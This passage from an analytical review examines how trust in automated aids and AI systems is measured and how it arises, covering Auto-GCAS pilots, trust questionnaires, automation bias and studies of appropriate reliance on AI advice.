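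Distrust of an institution could make applicants avoid its AI or prefer it. In one field experiment that Irlenbusch describes, telling applicants for a technology job that AI would assess them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. Women who expect the company's recruiters to be biased may see its algorithm as protection. In another study, candidates were less interested in public-sector job offers when they learned that AI had been used to find them. So the same organisation can make its AI look better or worse, depending on what people think the alternative is.

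Managers who use hiring algorithms are closer to operators. In one set of experiments, many would not delegate hiring decisions to an algorithm that outperformed them, because they overestimated their own ability. Explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make them more willing to do so, but feedback on their own mistakes did. Irlenbusch mentions scepticism about the institution's motives as one possible reason for such resistance, along with overconfidence and a wish to stay in control. These results directly support only overconfidence, so they are weak evidence that operators reject aids because they distrust their employers.

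Irlenbusch uses "trust" mainly to mean behaviour, which is closer to what Lee and See call reliance. The distinction matters because employers can change reliance without changing anyone's opinion of an aid. In one experiment in the review, people followed an algorithm's advice more when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. In another study, experienced workers were more reluctant to follow algorithms because they felt more accountable for the results of bad advice.

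### Starting, relying and forgiving errors

Institutional backing probably makes people more willing to start using a system. The test pilots said it did, and the drivers' ratings of imaginary cars suggest the same. The effect seems moderate in both cases. The test pilots respected the developers but still trusted the system less than it deserved, and only about half of the drivers' opinion of a brand carried over to their ratings of its imaginary cars.

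There is much less evidence that a good reputation increases reliance. None of the Auto-GCAS studies compared how often pilots with different opinions of the system's developers left it on. Use also depended on unit policy, which varied in the first round. Some units flew with the system off, so a pilot who trusted it might have had little chance to rely on it. Institutions most clearly influence reliance through rules, pay and blame, which can work without trust.

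It is harder to judge whether an institution's backing sustains operators' trust after an aid makes errors. Auto-GCAS made many errors early on, and pilots were uncertain about it, yet their trust later rose. In the first year of interviews, pilots tended to attribute faults to hardware problems (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*). Lyons adds that technical information was important in explaining the errors.

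In the Beta model, such an explanation can limit the loss of trust. An operator who starts with Beta(8, 2) expects 80 per cent accuracy. After five errors in a row, she would expect 8/15, or 53 per cent. If she blames the hardware and gives each error a fifth of the normal weight, she would still expect 8/11, or 73 per cent.

Discounting errors in this way makes sense only if someone fixes the hardware. A pilot heading toward a mountain is in the same danger whether the software or a sensor has failed. An explanation from a trusted engineer could therefore lead the pilot to keep trusting a system that is no longer reliable, and the pilot would have to take the engineer's word that the repair had worked.

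A good reputation may not protect an aid if nobody explains its errors. In the luggage-screening experiment, the less reliable aid labeled "expert" ended up with less influence than an equally accurate one labeled "novice". The Auto-GCAS case differs in many ways, but it seems important that people investigated the system's errors and worked on them, while the "expert" aid had only a label. By the third round, pilots knew that a fix was coming for a new type of needless recovery. Screeners who report false alarms and get no response have no reason to expect fewer of them, even if their aid is certified.

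## Whether questionnaires and behaviour can tell the kinds apart

The Auto-GCAS surveys could not show whether pilots' trust in the system was separate from their trust in the institution behind it. To show that two kinds of trust are distinct, researchers would want to find that people's answers about one vary separately from their answers about the other, that some causes change one but not the other, and that the two lead operators to act differently in some situations. There is less evidence on the second point than on the first, and the least on the third.

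### What factor analysis can find

Factor analysis identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Suppose 500 baggage screeners rate six statements about an aid, three on its accuracy and three on its honesty. If those who agree with one statement about accuracy usually agree with the other two, but their views on accuracy don't help predict their views on honesty, the analysis will find two groups. It treats each group as the result of an underlying attitude, or *factor*. An exploratory analysis derives the groups from the answers, while a confirmatory analysis tests a grouping the researchers chose in advance.

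Distinct attitudes can form a single factor. Measurements of arms and legs would mostly do so, because tall people have longer arms and longer legs. Similarly, trust in an airport and trust in its aid might rise and fall together if well-run airports buy better aids. A single attitude can also produce two factors, because the wording alone may lead people to answer negative statements differently from positive ones.

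Default trust is also hard to identify from a questionnaire because it depends on when an operator trusts an aid. A screener who agrees that "I can trust the system" before her first shift is reporting default trust, but if she agrees after a month, she is mostly reporting learned trust. Researchers therefore can't find default trust as a factor in one set of answers, and have to ask operators before they have used the aid.

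### Ten factors from 62 questionnaires

In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) reviewed 173 experiments on trust in automation, robots and computers, and found 62 different questionnaires. In about a third of the experiments, the researchers used questionnaires they had developed themselves. Despite the variety of names, Razin and Feigh identified ten recurring factors in the better-tested questionnaires.

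Three of these factors are specific beliefs about a system. *Capability-based trust* is the belief that it can do the job reliably. *Structural trust* is the belief that it will keep to the norms, laws and agreements the user expects. *Affective trust* is the belief that it will support the user's goals. Of 25 questionnaires, 19 measured capability-based trust, 15 affective trust and 9 structural trust.

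In Razin and Feigh's proposed structure, people start with some faith in technology in general. Familiarity, a sense that the situation is normal and an emotional response then help them form a picture of how the system understands their work together. This picture supports the three specific beliefs, which contribute to general trust, and general trust influences whether people intend to use the system.

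Razin and Feigh combined results from 15 studies to estimate partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related when other measured factors are held constant. The partial correlation with general trust was 0.47 for capability-based trust, 0.40 for structural trust and 0.37 for affective trust, so general trust seems to involve more than competence. Capability-based trust was also more closely related to the intention to use a system (0.28) than structural trust was (0.12), but the 0.12 comes from a single study.

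The evidence is mixed on whether capability-based and structural trust have different causes. In one of Razin and Feigh's own experiments, familiarity affected capability-based trust but not structural trust. In the combined results, however, familiarity had almost the same relationship with both (0.23 and 0.21). Of the 29 relationships they examined, 15 rested on one study and only nine on three or more.

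Despite their names, structural and affective trust do not correspond well to impersonal and interpersonal-style trust. Structural trust concerns whether the system will follow the rules, not whether a regulator will enforce them. Affective trust covers questions about the system's benevolence and helpfulness and about its developers' intentions, so, like purpose in Lee and See's scheme, it combines trust in the machine with trust in its makers. Questions about reputation come under familiarity, and some questions about designers and sellers come under general trust, so impersonal trust is spread across several factors.

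A questionnaire that Moritz Körber published in 2018 comes closer to separating trust in the makers from trust in the machine, because it includes two statements about the developers' intentions. In Körber's data, these fell into the same factor as the statements about how understandable and predictable the system was. Two statements are too few, though, to show that people don't make the distinction.

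### The Jian scale

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation is a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They developed it by studying which words people associate with trust. Seven statements are positive, such as "The system is reliable", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Trust and distrust had correlations of about −0.95 in their data, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one scale.

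Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other badly. The bad chatbot, for example, said that the sky was brown. The table shows how well one-factor and two-factor models fitted people's ratings.

| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
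|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A single factor failed on all three measures, while separate factors for trust and distrust passed on two. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, well short of the −1 expected of perfect opposites. Positive feelings were also more strongly correlated with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

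Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might have produced the two factors, since all the distrust statements are negative. They still recommend separate scores, partly because an average can hide important differences. For example, a new screener with no opinion of an aid might score 2 out of 7 on both trust and distrust, while an experienced colleague who relies on it for knives but is wary of it for explosives might score 6 on both. If researchers reversed the distrust ratings and averaged all 12 statements, the two screeners would get 3.7 and 4.3, both close to the middle of the scale.

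However, the two factors distinguish trust from distrust, not one kind of trust from another. The positive statements cover both reliability and integrity, so the factors don't show whether people separate a machine's competence from its honesty.

### Two reasons for the same loss of trust

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the Jian scale and a short version that keeps only its statements about confidence in the system, its reliability and being able to trust it. In two of the studies, with about 180 people each, participants read about an AI assistant that had helped them choose a phone plan.

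In one study, the assistant either found a good plan or recommended one with poor reception and too little data. In the other, it either ranked plans by quality or put sponsors' plans first without saying so. The table shows average trust out of 7.

| What varied | Questionnaire | Bad assistant | Good assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Full scale | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
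| Performance | Short version | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.56 |
| Integrity | Full scale | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.60 |
| Integrity | Short version | 2.92 | 5.30 | 2.38 |

On the full scale, poor performance and hidden sponsorship reduced trust scores by exactly the same amount, so a researcher who saw only the scores could not tell which had caused the drop. Scores on the short version also fell sharply in response to the hidden sponsorship, although none of its statements mentions integrity.

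The customer with the sponsored plan also paid more than necessary, so the dishonest assistant had performed badly too. A cleaner test would use an assistant that hid its sponsorship but still recommended the best plan. Poor results could not then explain any drop in trust.

McGrath and colleagues provide better evidence about where trust comes from. In these two studies, scores on both questionnaires rose with people's general tendency to trust machines (correlations from 0.23 to 0.58) but were not significantly related to their tendency to trust other people (from −0.02 to 0.14). This suggests that the tendency to trust machines is not just the tendency to trust people extended to machines. The finding doesn't rule out interpersonal-style trust, because someone who generally likes machines could still think that a particular chatbot is sincere.

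### What the statements can detect

The same answer can reflect different kinds of trust, as these examples show.

| Statement or topic | Where it appears | What agreement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "My tendency to trust machines is high" | A scale of propensity to trust machines | A disposition that may lead to default trust |
| "The system is reliable" | Jian scale | Good experience of the aid, or confidence in whoever approved it |
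| "The system has integrity" | Jian scale | The aid is honest, it is technically sound, or its makers are honest |
| "I can trust the AI assistant" | Short version | Any of the three kinds of trust |
| The chatbot would be sincere | Pitts and Motamedi's student survey | Probably interpersonal-style trust |
| The organisation's crucial equipment is reliable | Vanhala's scale of trust in an employer | Trust in the employer or in its equipment |

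The word "integrity" is especially ambiguous. In Jian and colleagues' original data, people grouped it with honour when thinking about other people but not when thinking about machines. Razin and Feigh suggest that for a machine it may mean something closer to soundness. They also note that the final scale, which researchers mostly use to study machines, is based on the word groups for trust between people.

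Surveys that separate human-like from system-like trust are better at detecting interpersonal-style trust, but they rarely include questions about the regulator or employer. A questionnaire for all three kinds would need to name each object of trust, include a rating taken before first use, and have separate questions about accuracy and good faith for both the institution and the machine.

Even that questionnaire could miss trust that consists of having no doubts. Razin and Feigh warn that asking about deception can make people suspicious.

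### Why people follow an aid

Researchers can watch what an operator does instead of asking her questions that may put doubts in her mind. But a screener who opens every bag the aid outlines may trust the aid, be too busy to examine the image, fear blame for a missed weapon, or be following a rule.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend. Many respondents did not think the tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Anyone who looked only at how often they used the tools might have concluded that they trusted the tools.

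Researchers could tell these reasons apart by changing one condition at a time. Each row below gives a change that should make a screener follow the aid less often if that row's reason applies to her.

| Reason for following the aid | Change that should reduce it |
|---|---|
| Trust in the aid's record | She learns that many past alerts were wrong |
| Trust in the certifier | She learns that the certifier skipped its tests |
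| Interpersonal-style trust | The aid seems insincere but is as accurate as before |
| Workload | The queue gets shorter |
| Fear of blame | The airport promises not to punish honest mistakes |
| Obedience to procedure | The airport makes following the aid optional |

### Weak and strong automation bias

A more detailed record of behaviour can rule out some explanations. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an aid when other evidence contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues divide it into two types. In *weak automation bias*, the operator follows the aid without checking contrary evidence that is easily available. In *strong automation bias*, she knows about the evidence and follows the aid anyway. For example, if the aid gives no alert, a baggage screener with weak bias might clear a suitcase without studying the image, while a screener with strong bias might see what looks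 like a knife and still clear the suitcase.

A person's final action often doesn't show which kind of trust was involved. In a 1992 flight-simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Some may never have looked at the instruments that contradicted the advice, while others may have looked and still believed the checklist.

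Researchers can detect weak bias by recording what people check. In one study, 120 final-year medical students made more prescribing errors when a computer gave them wrong advice, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. They could have checked less because they trusted the computer by default or because they wanted to save effort.

To detect strong bias, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice. In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI. Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 67 followed advice that contradicted the expert's own assessment. Of these changes, 29 improved the estimate and 38 replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one.

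Jovchevski and colleagues attribute strong bias to excessive trust. One objection is that the pathologists may simply have lacked confidence in their own estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive if it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, whatever the operator thinks of her own abilities. This reply deals well with whether the pathologists relied on the AI too much, but it doesn't explain why they did.

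A cooperation game they also describe deals with the objection better. Among players who thought their partner was very likely to refuse to cooperate, only 6 per cent cooperated without advice, but 44 per cent did when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from an expert had no significant effect. Low confidence alone would probably have made players listen to the expert too, so something about the AI label seems to have mattered. They might have trusted AI in general, the people who make it or this particular adviser, and the experiment does not show which.

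### Following a chatbot's bad security advice

People may also follow advice they doubt because they think they are supposed to. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The researchers told participants they were testing how useful the chatbot was. Participants completed five tasks on a simulated Windows computer, such as choosing a password and setting up antivirus software.

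The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none.

Participants had the least trust in the bad advice about encryption and screen locks, which conflicted with their own knowledge or intuition. They generally trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's explanation (one program might catch what another missed) fitted what they already believed. Those who accepted the antivirus advice may have had no doubts to overcome.

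The remark in the title sounds like strong automation bias, but it could also describe obedience. The instructions for the password task told participants to create a secure password "based on the advice of the AI chatbot". They could not check the advice online, and because the laptop was simulated, a weak password put none of their own data at risk. Lit and colleagues show that people can follow advice they doubt, but not that they do so out of trust. If half the participants had been free to ignore the chatbot, comparing the two groups would have shown how much the instructions mattered.

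### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should have. It recommends that researchers agree on standard measures of appropriate reliance instead of using trust ratings or simple agreement with the AI. Ten of the studies used a pair of measures that compare people's answers before and after they see the advice.

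*Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. If this happens with 20 suitcases and the screener switches to the right answer for 15, she scores 15/20, or 0.75. *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. If there are ten of these and she keeps her own answer for six, she scores 0.6. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, while someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1.

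These measures show how well people distinguish good advice from bad, but not why they follow it. A screener who trusts the aid blindly and one who follows it because a strict rule requires it would get the same scores, 1 and 0. The method can also change the behaviour it measures. A screener who has to judge each image before she sees the aid's answer can't skip the image, so the experiment removes one of the main opportunities for weak automation bias.

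The review also recommends more research on why people rely on AI inappropriately, including measures of their expertise and confidence. Twenty of the 22 studies tested people without relevant expertise, and most measured one-off interactions. The review recommends testing professionals and following people as they and the system change. Such studies could also show what happens to default trust as operators gain experience.

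### Separating the cues

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which Schlicker, Baum and colleagues describe in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, suggests a more direct way to study the kinds of trust. It assumes that people can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness and have to infer it from cues, much as they might infer that a talkative person in colourful clothes is an extravert.

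The accuracy of this inference depends on whether a cue is relevant to the system's actual trustworthiness, whether it is available, and whether the person detects it and uses it properly. An aid's certificate might be highly relevant but locked in a manager's office. The screener easily detects the aid's friendly voice, but the voice may be unrelated to how well the aid finds weapons. The aid's record is relevant, but she sees only part of it.

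Cues can also pass from one person to another. A certifier assesses the aid and issues a certificate, which influences the airport manager. The manager's praise then influences the screener, who may think that two people have independently vouched for the aid, although the manager only read the certificate.

An experiment could vary the certificate, the voice and the record separately, using two versions of each and eight groups of screeners. Ratings before the first bag would show how much the certificate and the voice affect default trust, and later ratings would show whether their influence fades as evidence accumulates.

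But different cues can still affect a single attitude. In Schlicker and colleagues' model, they all contribute to perceived trustworthiness, which then influences trust. If the certificate and the voice both raised trust, this would show that trust has several sources, which is already part of the default view.

A harder test would compare screeners who expected the same accuracy from the aid, with equal confidence, but for different reasons. Researchers could then tell everyone that the certificate was forged, or that the voice was designed to win people over. If each piece of news mainly affected the screeners who had relied on that cue, it would show that they remembered why they trusted the aid. The case for distinct kinds of trust would be stronger if the same mistake by the aid made one group angry with the certifier, made another feel betrayed by the aid, and made a third merely lower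 their estimate of its accuracy.
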